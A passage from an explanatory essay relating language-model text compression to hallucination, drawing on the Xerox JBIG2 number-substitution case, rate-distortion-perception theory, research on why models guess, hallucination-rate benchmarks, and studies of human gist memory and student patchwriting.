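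If the compressed size includes the model's weights, Qwen3-14B needs 112,001 bits per byte to store Greene's news articles, while gzip needs 3.03. Even the smaller Qwen3-0.6B needs 4,801. Counting the weights also raises Chinchilla's compressed size for enwik9 from 8.3 percent of the original to 14,008 percent, or about 140 gigabytes for a one-gigabyte file.

The weights are a fixed size, so they matter less as the file grows. Qwen3-0.6B saves 1.67 bits per byte compared with zstd, and its weights take up 4.8 billion bits. Greene calculates that it therefore breaks even with zstd at about 2.88 gigabytes of similar text. The same calculation gives about 60 gigabytes for Qwen3-14B, which would need about 530 gigabytes to overtake Qwen3-0.6B. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* gives the example of a model that is a terabyte bigger than another and saves an extra hundredth of a bit per byte. It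 would need about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size.

Small models can compress well even when the file is only a gigabyte. Delétang and colleagues trained one with 3.2 million parameters on the first tenth of enwik9, and it compressed the whole file to 17.7 percent of its original size, counting the model's weights. LZMA2, the best conventional program they tried, compressed it to 23.0 percent.

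Whether the weights should count depends on what we want to know. They matter if we are asking whether Qwen3-14B is a sensible way to archive a megabyte of news. But someone who already has the model needs only another 75 kilobytes to store the articles, and the restored copy is exact whether or not we count the weights.

### Coding while training

Prequential coding can use a large model without sending its weights. The encoder and decoder both start with an untrained model and train it on the text as they go.

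A coin shows how it works. Suppose someone wants to send the results of ten tosses of a coin that may be biased. Both sides agree to estimate the probability of heads before each toss as

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

If all ten tosses come up heads, the successive estimates are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ..., 10/11. Their product is 1/11, so the record takes log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits, instead of 10. The sender doesn't have to tell the receiver that the coin is biased, because the receiver learns this from the tosses already decoded.

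With a language model, the encoder and decoder generate the same random starting weights from a shared seed. The encoder uses the model to code a batch of text, the decoder restores the batch, and both then train their copies on it. The copies stay identical, so the process can repeat with the next batch. The total compressed length is the sum of the surprisals during training (the area under the training-loss curve) plus the length of the small training program.

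The early batches take many bits because the model still predicts badly, but the method can compress very well overall. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used it to send the labels of a standard collection of handwritten digits, and needed only about 2 percent of the bits in the uncompressed labels. According to *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, a program by Fabrice Bellard that trains a 56-million-parameter network this way compressed enwik9 better than CMIX, a leading conventional compressor. The main drawback is that the decoder has to repeat the whole training run.

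Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that a prequential code has to encode every unpredictable detail of the text, even if the model learns nothing from it. If Qwen3's loss averaged 3 bits per token over its 36 trillion training tokens, the code would take up 13.5 terabytes. A receiver could decode it to get all 144 terabytes of text, word for word, and a trained copy of Qwen3. But that copy would be no better at quoting the text than any other copy of Qwen3, because most of the exact wording was in the code and not in the weights.

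### How many bits the wording takes

Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who funds the compression contest, argues that any lossy compressor can become a lossless one. The compressor can ignore noise such as spelling mistakes, and the decoder can restore it from a table of errors. This is one of his replies to the objection that lossless compressors waste effort on such noise.

The closer the lossy version is to the original, the shorter such a table is. Suppose a lossy compressor restores a 1,000-word article with five wrong words. Each correction takes about 10 bits for the position and, with a vocabulary the size of Qwen3's, about 17 bits for the right word, so five corrections take about 135 bits.

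Suppose the compressor has paraphrased the article and changed 600 of the words. The table of errors would take over 16,000 bits, whereas Qwen3-14B could code the whole article from scratch in about 3,600. A better way to recover the original from the paraphrase would be to give the model the paraphrase as context and code the original using the model's predictions. The paraphrase would already supply the content, so the residual would mostly specify the wording.

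Mahoney estimates that it takes about 10 bits to specify which of 1,000 possible wordings a sentence uses, and argues against a contest for lossy text compression partly because discarding the wording would save so little. Such a contest would also need human judges to decide whether the restored text was good enough.

At 0.60 bits per byte, a sentence of 120 characters takes 72 bits, so by Mahoney's estimate the choice of wording accounts for about a seventh of them. But the figure of 1,000 versions is only an illustration. Ten places in the sentence with two equally good options each would give 1,024 versions, and four options each would give about a million, or 20 bits. In a longer text, five points that can come in any order have 120 possible orders, which adds about 7 bits.

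Relative entropy coding, which Qiu and colleagues use, helps explain why we can subtract the bits for the wording in this way. The sender and receiver share a random seed, so both can generate the same numbered list of sentences from the receiver's model. The sender finds a suitable sentence in the list and transmits its number. A particular sentence with a surprisal of 72 bits turns up about once in 2⁷² entries, so its number takes about 72 bits. If any of 1,000 equally probable wordings will do, a suitable sentence turns up about once in 2⁶² entries, so its number takes about 62 bits.

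No computer could search a list that long, and the technique's overhead of a few bits would cancel the saving on a single sentence. But the calculation shows that the number of bits needed depends on how many different texts the receiver would accept. If the receiver would accept any typical sentence, the sender could choose the first one on the list and send almost nothing.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

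Researchers who work on lossy text compression have to decide which reconstructions are acceptable. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) deletes words, has a language model restore them, and measures how much of the meaning survives. *SemanticZip* (2026) accepts any reconstruction that is nearly as useful as the original for some task. For example, if a traveller asks not to have a rental car, the reconstructed request has to include this but can word it in any way.

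*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) goes much further and preserves only the correctness of the final answer. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, tries to solve a problem and then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, such as whether it applied a tax rate to the right items. Claude Opus, a large Anthropic model, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution.

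The sender and receiver can each run an identical copy of Haiku, which produces the same attempt and the same questions. The sender therefore only has to transmit Opus's ten answers, which take one bit each.

Opus's full responses to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, average 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits if every token in the vocabulary is treated as equally probable. Ten bits are 0.0006 of that. Across the eight sets of problems, the ratios range from 0.0006 to 0.0037, and Rinberg and colleagues compare them with about 0.08 for lossless coding of Wikipedia. Lossless coding of the AIME responses themselves is a closer comparison. A smaller language model could code them at a ratio of 0.073, or roughly 1,300 bits each. When Opus first rewrote its solution as briefly as possible, the ratio fell to 0.039, or roughly 700 bits.

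These ratios look less impressive given how often the ten bits failed. The table gives the percentage of problems that Haiku solved after the questions, counting only those that Haiku initially got wrong and Opus could solve. As a control, Rinberg and colleagues also had Haiku answer its own questions, which required no bits from Opus.

| Problems | Haiku answers | Opus answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
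| Grade-school mathematics | 19.1% | 23.3% | 0.0031 |
| Geometry | 28.1% | 37.3% | 0.0009 |
| AIME | 10.8% | 6.9% | 0.0006 |
| Short Python programs | 36.4% | 37.9% | 0.0037 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.5% | 7.9% | 0.0008 |

Most of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. Opus's answers added nine percentage points in geometry and much less elsewhere, although Opus could see the correct solution while it answered. In 31 percent of the successful cases, Opus answered yes to every question.

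The most extreme ratio, 0.0006, is for AIME, where Haiku did slightly worse with Opus's help than without it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so Opus could have sent the answer itself in ten bits and been right every time on these problems. The Python programs are a fairer test because the answers are too long for this shortcut, but the gain there was only 1.5 points. The experiment shows how few bits a receiver may need if it has a capable model and needs only the result, but it doesn't show that ten bits can replace a long solution.

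### What the decoder receives

Rinberg and colleagues conclude more generally that two parties who share a model need to transmit only the difference between what the model would produce anyway and what the sender wants to convey. For an exact text, that difference is the full residual. It is somewhat smaller if any wording will do, and it can be a few bits or none if only the final answer matters.

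An ordinary chatbot receives a prompt and some random numbers. The prompt "Explain inflation" greatly narrows the content but contains almost no information about any particular textbook's wording. The random numbers determine the wording, so the result is a paraphrase.

However, a prompt can also contain the missing information. A model that can only paraphrase a news article from memory can quote it word for word, with no change to its weights, once a user pastes it into the prompt. The right tokens are then in the prompt, so the model can give nearly every one a probability close to 1. A chatbot that looks up web pages can quote them for the same reason. Chiang's fourth step, that ChatGPT rephrases because it has lost the wording, therefore applies only when a chatbot answers from its weights alone.

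## How missing details are replaced by plausible ones

A chatbot that answers from its weights alone is missing facts as well as wording, but the gaps aren't visible in its answers. When it lacks the right date or book title, it usually gives a wrong one that looks just as definite. Some photocopiers had the same fault years before ChatGPT, and the mechanism is easier to follow in them.

### Wrong numbers from a photocopier

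In July 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox copier and noticed that the copy gave the area of one room as about 22 square metres and that of the much larger room next to it as 14. Kriesel reports in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that several of the room sizes were wrong although every digit was clearly readable. In a cost table from the same kind of machine, a 65 had become an 85. That error was noticed only because the numbers in such tables usually run in ascending order.

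The copiers saved their scans in JBIG2, a format for images of text. A JBIG2 encoder typically cuts the page into small patches and groups the ones that look alike. It stores one patch for each group and the places where that patch belongs. This saves a lot of space, because a page may contain hundreds of copies of the letter e. If the matching is too loose, a small 6 can end up in a group whose stored patch is an 8, and the decoder then puts a crisp 8 where the 6 was.

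JBIG2 also has a lossless mode, in which the encoder saves the differences between each original patch and its substitute. The decoder can use these differences, called the residual, to turn the 8 back into a 6. Kriesel could not inspect Xerox's software but concludes that it did not save the residual, so he blames Xerox's encoder and not the format.

A JPEG encoder with too few bits would have blurred the digit, and a reader would have seen that it was illegible. The Xerox copiers assembled the page from patches that were already legible, so they could not blur a digit in this way. A language model likewise assembles its text from whole tokens, so its words stay clear even when information has been lost.

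The fault went unnoticed for eight years in machines that, according to resellers, numbered in the hundreds of thousands. Xerox's support staff had never heard of it, although the manuals warned that the "normal" compression setting could substitute characters. Xerox at first recommended a higher setting, but Kriesel reproduced the error there too. Xerox then confirmed a software bug that affected every setting, and its patch removed the pattern matching.

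Kriesel points out that even the correct digits in such a scan can't be used as evidence of what was on the original page, because nobody can tell them from substituted ones. In 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archives.

### Accuracy and realism

Rate-distortion theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded, gives the smallest average distortion that any compression scheme can achieve with a given number of bits. But distortion measures how much each output differs from its original, not whether the output looks genuine, and a wrong room size can look perfectly genuine.

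*Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) added realism to the theory as a third quantity, measured by comparing the statistics of the outputs as a group with those of the originals. Realism is perfect when the statistics are the same, even if no output matches its own original. For example, a decoder that ignored its input and produced random natural photographs would have perfect realism, but its outputs would almost never match the originals.

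Let X be the original and X̂ the output. Blau and Michaeli define the number of bits needed as

R(D, P) = the minimum of I(X; X̂), subject to average distortion ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P,

where I(X; X̂) is the information the output carries about the original, and d is a distance between the two groups' probability distributions. Perfect realism means P = 0. They prove that, under mild conditions, requiring perfect realism costs either extra bits or extra distortion. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes the conflict as one between reproducing each individual original faithfully and matching the statistics of the source.

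Suppose, as the simplest case, that a database has lost everyone's height and retains only the average, 170 cm, and the variance, σ² = 100 cm² (a standard deviation of 10 cm). If it returns 170 cm for everyone, the mean squared error is σ², or 100 cm². But the list is obviously not a set of real measurements, because all the heights are identical.

To look realistic, the database could instead draw a random height Y for each person from the same distribution as the real heights X. X and Y are independent and have the same average, so the mean squared error is

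E[(X − Y)²] = Var(X) + Var(Y) = σ² + σ² = 2σ²,

or 200. The list now looks like a real one, and its squared error is twice as large.

Blau and Michaeli prove that, for any number of bits, requiring perfect realism at most doubles the smallest possible squared error, and the increase is usually smaller. If the heights follow a bell curve, the smallest possible errors are as follows.

| Bits stored per height | Squared error of the best estimate | Squared error with perfect realism |
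|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 25 | 26.8 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 6.35 |

When two bits are kept for each height, making the reconstructed heights realistic adds almost no error. It adds a lot of error only where little or no information has survived, and those are the details a reader would most need a warning about.

The same is true of yes-or-no facts. If one person in ten has some trait and the records are lost, answering "no" for everyone is wrong 10 percent of the time. Answering "yes" for a random tenth of the people looks more realistic but is wrong 18 percent of the time.

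A chatbot that picks tokens according to the model's probabilities is close to the realistic end of this trade-off. Training moves these probabilities towards how often each continuation occurs in real text, so sampled text has roughly the statistics of real text. A programmer can instead have the chatbot always choose the most probable token, which is more like answering 170 cm every time, although the result is still made of definite words.

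### A forgotten birthday

Suppose a language model has stored what birthdays look like but nothing about when a certain person was born. After "was born on", it gives each of the 365 days a probability of about 1/365, so the right day has a surprisal of 8.5 bits. These probabilities accurately reflect how little the model has stored, but the user normally doesn't see them because the chatbot picks one day and prints it. The printed date, say "14 March", looks the same whether its probability was 0.99 or 0.003.

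The chatbot could also have answered "I don't know", which would not have been false, or "in autumn", which as a pure guess is right about one time in four. If the model had stored the season, which takes two bits, it could always have given the right one. A guess at the exact date is right one time in 365, yet it is the only one of the three answers that reads like knowledge.

Even the average date looks plausible. Giving everyone the birthday 2 July, the middle of the year, would minimize the squared error in days. A user who asked about one person would see an ordinary birthday, though asking about twenty would reveal the pattern.

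An exact database would have returned an empty result, and the quoting chatbot that Chiang imagines would have too if no web page gave the date. Either way, the user would learn that something was missing.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different one, such as "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". All three titles were believable for a computer scientist, but none was correct.

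### Facts that appear once or never

A person's birthday can be missing from a model either because training discarded it or because the training text never contained it. Kalai and colleagues' main mathematical result is about the second case.

Kalai and colleagues observe that we can use any language model to judge whether statements are true, by accepting those to which it gives a probability above some threshold. We can test this judge on an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones. They prove that, when many more false statements than true ones are possible, the model's rate of errors in the text it generates is at least about twice its rate of misjudgments on this test. For people whose birthdays were not in the training text, no judge can do much better than chance, so the rate of misjudgments is near one half and nearly every birthday the model generates for them is wrong.

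Kalai and colleagues estimate the number of such birthdays with a method due to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. In the same way, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a similar share of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays never appeared. They conclude that we should expect a base model, which has had only the initial training on text, to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts.

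The full theorem subtracts some corrections, which come to about two percentage points for birthdays when there are 100 million training examples. It also subtracts a term for poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about a fifth of the statements it gives a probability of 0.2 are true.

Calibration matters here because a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. But it would be a bad model of its training text, in which people mostly state birthdays and seldom say they don't know them. Reducing the training loss makes a model better calibrated, which leads it to state birthdays it has no information about. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but that version did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers.

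This proof doesn't depend on limited storage. A well-calibrated model large enough to store its whole training text word for word would be subject to the same bound. This is a problem for Chiang's account of hallucinations as compression artifacts, since compression can't lose a fact that was never in the training text.

### Facts that a model has stored too lossily

Two papers from 2026 derive false answers from limited storage instead. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, imagine N questions, each with K possible answers and no pattern that would help anyone guess. A learner sees the answers to M of the questions, has B bits in which to store them, and must then answer a question drawn at random from all N. They prove that

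error rate ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K).

The second term covers questions whose answers the learner never saw. It has to guess these and is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. The first term covers answers it did see, and δ(B/M) is the smallest error rate possible with B/M bits per answer. Storing one of ten equally likely answers exactly takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so a 160-bit memory holds about 48 answers. The table shows how well the same memory could do with more facts, according to the rate-distortion formula Wang and colleagues use.

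| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Best possible share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3.33 | 100% |
| 63 | 2.54 | 90% |
| 93 | 1.72 | 75% |
| 217 | 0.74 | 50% |

(These are limits for very long lists. A real code for so few facts would do somewhat worse.)

A learner that saw 217 facts could store 48 of them exactly and guess the rest from a list of ten options, which would give it about 65 correct answers. Storing all 217 imperfectly could give it up to about 108, so this is the better strategy if only the number of correct answers counts. The roughly 109 wrong answers would all be valid options from the same list, so they would look no different from the correct ones.

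To test whether real models behave this way, Wang and colleagues trained a small set of additional parameters to teach Qwen3-8B made-up facts. When they added more facts without adding parameters, the model made more mistakes on facts it had been trained on.

Facts with a pattern take up less room. If the answers to twenty questions follow from one fact, the model needs to store only that fact and a way to derive the answers. Models are therefore most likely to replace arbitrary details, such as dates, page numbers and prices, with plausible ones, and less likely to do so in subjects where one thing follows from another. A model could explain inflation well and still get the year of a particular price rise wrong.

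But their learner has to answer every question, so the theorem explains why it makes mistakes, but not why a model that can decline to answer would make something up.

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study how well a model can tell facts from plausible falsehoods. In one experiment, the facts are a list of 10,000 random 13-digit identification numbers. The model gets a number and must output its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the number is on the list.

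There are 10 trillion possible numbers, and an exact list would take about 31 bits per listed number. If only about 10 bits per listed number were available, a program could use a fixed rule to compute a 10-bit fingerprint from any number's digits. Instead of the list, it would store a table that returns the correct fingerprint for each listed number and an arbitrary one for any other number. This table would take slightly more than 10 bits per listed number. The program would accept a number if the table's fingerprint matched the computed one. It would accept every listed number, but also about one in 1,024 unlisted numbers, because two 10-bit fingerprints match by chance that often. Out of 10 trillion possible numbers, it would wrongly accept about 9.8 billion.

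One might expect a better program to spread its doubt around, with middling confidence for numbers it was unsure of. Guo and Li prove that this is not optimal. They score confidence in the same way as training scores a language model's predictions, by the logarithm of the probability, and they assume that facts are a tiny fraction of plausible statements. The best use of limited memory is then to give all the facts the same high confidence, to give a fraction q of the falsehoods exactly that confidence too, and to give the remaining falsehoods zero. The memory needed is

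bits per fact = log₂(1/q),

so 10 bits give q = 1/1,024, as in the fingerprint example.

Small networks came close to this prediction. Guo and Li trained some from scratch on 15,145 random strings of letters, and false strings fell in the same high-confidence range as true ones. They also adapted Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, to the identification numbers and to real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. In twelve such runs, the model used 14 to 22 percent more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors it made.

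A designer can set a stricter threshold for accepting statements, so that a model accepts fewer falsehoods but rejects more facts. With 10 bits per number, for example, a program that is allowed to reject half the listed numbers could in theory reduce its false acceptances from 9.8 billion to about 2.4 million. Limited memory still forces the model to make one kind of error or the other, and to accept no falsehoods it would have to reject everything or be given far more memory. If the model can look facts up in an outside source, its own storage no longer sets the limit.

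All this concerns random facts and yes-or-no judgments, so it doesn't tell us how often a chatbot will invent a date in conversation, but it does suggest that some false answers are much harder to detect than others. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, so asking again was enough to expose the guess, and Kalai and colleagues note that researchers already use such inconsistencies to find hallucinations. This works if the model has spread its probability over many answers. If the model gives a false answer the same high confidence as a real fact, it will probably repeat that answer when asked again.

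Kriesel found both kinds of error in the Xerox machines. The WorkCentre 7556 produced different wrong room sizes each time he scanned the plan, so a second scan would have raised suspicion. The WorkCentre 7535 made the same mistakes every time.

### Tests that reward guessing

When developers train a base model further to turn it into an assistant, they could teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0. The expected score for guessing is therefore never lower than the score for admitting ignorance, even when p is 1/365.

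Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gives partial credit. On those nine, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will beat an otherwise identical model that admits it, so developers who want a high score will prefer the one that guesses. This is an argument about incentives, and we can't tell from it how much of the guessing by real chatbots comes from such tests.

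Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, and with a threshold of 0.9 it costs nine. For a thousand forgotten birthdays, random guessing earns about 3 points under the usual marking. If wrong answers cost a point each, it loses about 995.

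In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It gives roughly one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer, and zero for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued in its announcement, much as Kalai and colleagues did, that tests without a penalty for errors encourage models to attempt every question. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists the test among the nine evaluations in the firm's Intelligence Index, a prominent overall ranking.

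### How often current models guess

The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. It leaves out the questions a model answered correctly and counts how many of the rest it answered wrongly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

A rate of 59 percent means that a model gave wrong answers to 59 percent of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that 59 percent of all its answers were false. If a model answered 60 questions in 100 correctly, it would have given wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40.

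The figures below for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The other figures come from Artificial Analysis' page for the current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. OpenAI's models ran at their maximum effort setting, and Google's two Gemini models ran at high effort.

| Model | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
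| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Command A+ | 14% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Missing information doesn't force a model to fabricate. Every model in the table failed to answer some questions correctly, so all of them have gaps in what they know, but they differ enormously in how often they fill those gaps with a guess. When Argon had no correct answer to give, it almost always declined or gave a partial answer.

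A low hallucination rate has to be read alongside the share of questions a model got right, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0 percent. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, answered 68 percent correctly, the most of any model on the page at the start of November. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have got about 22 percent wrong. Carbon's net score was 54, which, with its hallucination rate, implies that it got about 59 percent right and only 5 percent wrong. Fable 5.1 has the larger store of facts, but Carbon is more reliable when it answers, getting more than nine in ten right compared with about three in four for Fable 5.1.

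Carbon may have declined some questions it would have got right, as Guo and Li's trade-off would lead us to expect, but it is hard to say how many. A model can sometimes improve without such a loss, though. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. (That was on an older set of questions, so the 51 percent is not comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59.) The companies publish too little about how they train these models for outsiders to tell what made the difference.

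Declining to answer also makes a chatbot seem less knowledgeable. Suppose two chatbots have stored the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second gives a plausible date or title for each. To a user who can't check the answers and tends to trust fluent text, the first chatbot seems to know 60 answers and the second seems to know all 100.

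## Why readers treat paraphrase and fluency as signs of understanding

Teachers ask students to explain a chapter in their own words because this usually shows whether they understood it. People forget the wording of what they read much faster than its meaning, so a student who can still talk sensibly about the chapter the next day has probably kept the meaning. Readers who judge chatbots this way are using a rule that works fairly well with people.

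### How people remember a text

In the 1960s the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played 24 recorded passages to 96 people. After each passage they heard one test sentence and had to decide whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage or slightly changed. Some changes altered the meaning. Others altered only the form, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. The test came either straight after the original sentence or after another 80 or 160 syllables of the passage. (Eighty syllables take about 20 to 30 seconds to say.)

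People who heard the test sentence immediately were good at detecting every kind of change. Those who heard it 80 syllables later were close to guessing when only the form had changed, but were still good at detecting changes in meaning.

*Time-driven effects on processing grammatical agreement* describes a similar experiment that Sachs later ran with written texts. One text contained the sentence "A wealthy manufacturer, Mathew Bolton, sought out the young inventor". Four seconds after reading such a sentence, people could no longer tell whether it had said "wealthy" or "rich". After 80 seconds, they still did better than chance at noticing a version in which the inventor sought out the manufacturer.

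Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, explains such results by distinguishing two kinds of memory. A verbatim trace holds the surface details of an experience, and a gist trace holds its meaning. *Developing a gist-extraction typology based on journalistic lead writing* gives the example of three rectangles in a row, 30, 20 and 10 centimetres in size. The verbatim trace contains the three sizes, while the gist is that the rectangles get smaller from left to right. The gist takes far less storage. If each size could be any whole number up to 100, storing all three would take about 20 bits. Three different sizes can come in only six orders, so storing the order takes 2.6 bits.

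People rely mostly on gist, and *The impact of implicit scalar alternatives on the products of language comprehension* points out that this sometimes leads them to mistakenly recognize a sentence they never read because its meaning matches what they did read.

Psychologists disagree about how completely people forget the wording of a text. *Emotional Nuance Enhances Verbatim Retention of Written Materials* supports the view that people keep some of it in long-term memory along with the gist. *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading* suggests that earlier tests were not sensitive enough to detect it. In that experiment, people read a 32-page book chapter to assess how well it taught its subject, without being told that a memory test would follow. They later recognized some of the words, but that is far from being able to recite the chapter. For everyday purposes,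 Mahoney still seems right that people recall text poorly word for word but are very good at conveying its important ideas in different words.

A student who hasn't memorized a chapter and doesn't have the book can answer sensibly only by explaining what the chapter meant. The explanation is a less reliable sign of understanding if the book is open, because the student can reword the chapter one sentence at a time.

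A chatbot that answers from its weights looks like a student answering without the book. It gives a coherent answer without consulting or quoting a source. A reader who knows only how people do this will naturally assume that the chatbot does it the same way.

### A shortcut for judging competence

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) offers a more general explanation of why restating impresses us. We constantly have to decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. Ideally we would choose people with what the paper calls robust competence, meaning they succeed reliably across many situations, including unfamiliar ones. But robust competence is hard to observe. Collecting someone's track record takes a lot of work, and the record usually covers only routine conditions, so two people with the same record can still perform very differently when something unusual happens.

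Queloz and Beckmann suggest that people solve this problem by looking for understanding. Someone who understands a subject grasps how its parts are connected and can use those connections to work out what to do in a new case. In their example, a novice driver knows to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, but that rule covers only one situation. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid that circulates through the engine and that a faulty thermostat can block the circulation, and can use this knowledge to work out which repair will help.

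Understanding is also quick to check. Watching a mechanic deal with fifty different faults might take months, but the mechanic can explain in two minutes why a stuck thermostat makes an engine overheat. Queloz and Beckmann mention checking for understanding by asking for a summary or an explanation of the principle, asking what would happen if something were different, and setting an especially hard case. They call this account the Proxy Hypothesis because understanding serves as a proxy for competence that we cannot easily observe.

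On this account, paraphrase impresses us because it looks like the answer to one of these checks. The check works partly because people know others will use it. A doctor who wants patients to trust a diagnosis has a reason to learn to explain it briefly, so in people the abilities to explain and to diagnose tend to develop together.

Readers who treat paraphrase and fluency as signs of understanding are sometimes wrong. Queloz and Beckmann note that some very bad lecturers understand their subjects very well, and that a chess grandmaster may have a sound feel for a position without being able to put it into words. A poor explanation is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks understanding.

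They think the signs of understanding are reliable because faking them is difficult, "at least for human agents". They have in mind a person who consistently explains the subject, predicts new cases, answers "what if" questions, solves hard problems and makes errors that follow a pattern. Restating a text is at most part of explaining the subject, so their account does not support judging even people by paraphrase alone.

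### Why the shortcut is weaker for a language model

A proxy works only while it correlates with what we care about. Suppose a driving examiner has time to test only parallel parking. That would be reasonable for human learners, because those who have practised enough to park well have usually practised the rest of driving too. A car with automatic parking would pass easily without any such practice, using a system that can't handle a roundabout.

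Language models are trained on far more text than any person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 3.5 billion words in 80 years. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, reading the 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3's training text would take about 8,000 such lifetimes. That text must include a great many explanations of common subjects such as inflation, in styles ranging from nursery rhyme to central bank report. A model trained on them can draw on many examples to word a new explanation, whether or not it could work out the effects of an unusual policy.

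Queloz and Beckmann also point out that competence can come from different sources. Achilles wins his battles largely through strength, speed and reflexes, while Kepler's success in predicting planetary motion comes almost entirely from understanding it. If an unfamiliar creature won every battle, we could not tell from its victories alone whether it was strong or a brilliant tactician. Similarly, a language model's fluent explanation may come from understanding, but we can't rule out most of the alternatives as we could with a person.

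### Students who rework sentences

Even people can reword a source without understanding it. In 1986 the writing scholar Rebecca Moore Howard noticed that nine of the 26 students in a class at Colgate University could not write about complex sources without relying on the sources' phrasing. Howard used the term "patchwriting" for the way they joined borrowed phrases into new sentences, deleted words that seemed irrelevant, changed the grammar and substituted synonyms from a thesaurus.

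Gardiner, of the University of Alabama, discusses an example in which a student seems to have replaced every third word with a synonym and moved some of the sentences around. The result makes little sense, which Gardiner takes as a sign that the student had not understood the source. But patchwriting can be much smoother. A student with a good vocabulary could rewrite "The central bank raised interest rates to curb demand" as "To restrain spending, the bank put up the cost of borrowing" without knowing why more expensive loans would make people spend less.

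The Citation Project, a study of research papers by American first-year students, measured how common this is. Jamieson (2013), in *Reading and Engaging Sources*, reports results for 174 papers from 16 colleges and universities. Writing teachers compared each of the 1,911 citations in the sampled pages with its source. They counted a passage as paraphrase if it restated the source in fresh language, and as patchwriting if it stayed close to the source's wording or sentence structure. A summary had to restate the main points of at least three consecutive sentences in fresh language, at no more than half the original length.

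| How the student used the source | Share of citations | Papers with at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation, marked as such | 41.5% | 91.4% |
| Paraphrase | 31.9% | 77.6% |
| Patchwriting | 16.0% | 52.3% |
| Summary | 6.3% | 40.8% |
| Copying without quotation marks | 4.3% | 19.0% |

Most of the papers with patchwriting also contained proper paraphrase, often of the same source. In one example, a student reused 27 of the 41 words in a sentence about cannabis research, along with three more in altered form and six near-synonyms. The student paraphrased the same web page correctly elsewhere in the paper. Jamieson thinks most readers would have taken both kinds of passage for paraphrase or summary, and that teachers tend to treat such passages as proof that a student has engaged with a source's ideas.

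The rarity of summaries is more informative than the patchwriting. In 94 percent of the citations, the students worked from only one or two sentences. Howard, Serviss and Rodrigue (2010), in *Writing from Sources, Writing from Sentences*, had found the same habit in a smaller study of 18 papers, none of which summarized a source. They point out that students who write from single sentences don't have to understand the source. To summarize an article, a student has to decide which points matter and how they are related, but can reword a single sentence without doing either.

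The Citation Project examined what students wrote and did not test their comprehension, so it does not prove that they failed to understand what they read. Jamieson repeats the reading researcher Peter Winograd's warning that people who summarize badly may still have understood the text and what is important in it. But the project does show that teachers cannot safely infer comprehension from reworded sentences.

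*When college students' attempts at paraphrasing become instances of potential plagiarism* (Roig, 1999) measures accuracy more directly. Students had to paraphrase a two-sentence paragraph as well as they could. Between 41 and 68 percent of their versions contained copied runs of at least five consecutive words, depending on how strictly Roig counted them. When another group paraphrased a similar but easier paragraph from a textbook, only 9 to 19 percent copied as much. But 50 percent of the versions of the easier paragraph distorted the original, almost the same as the 52 percent for the harder one.

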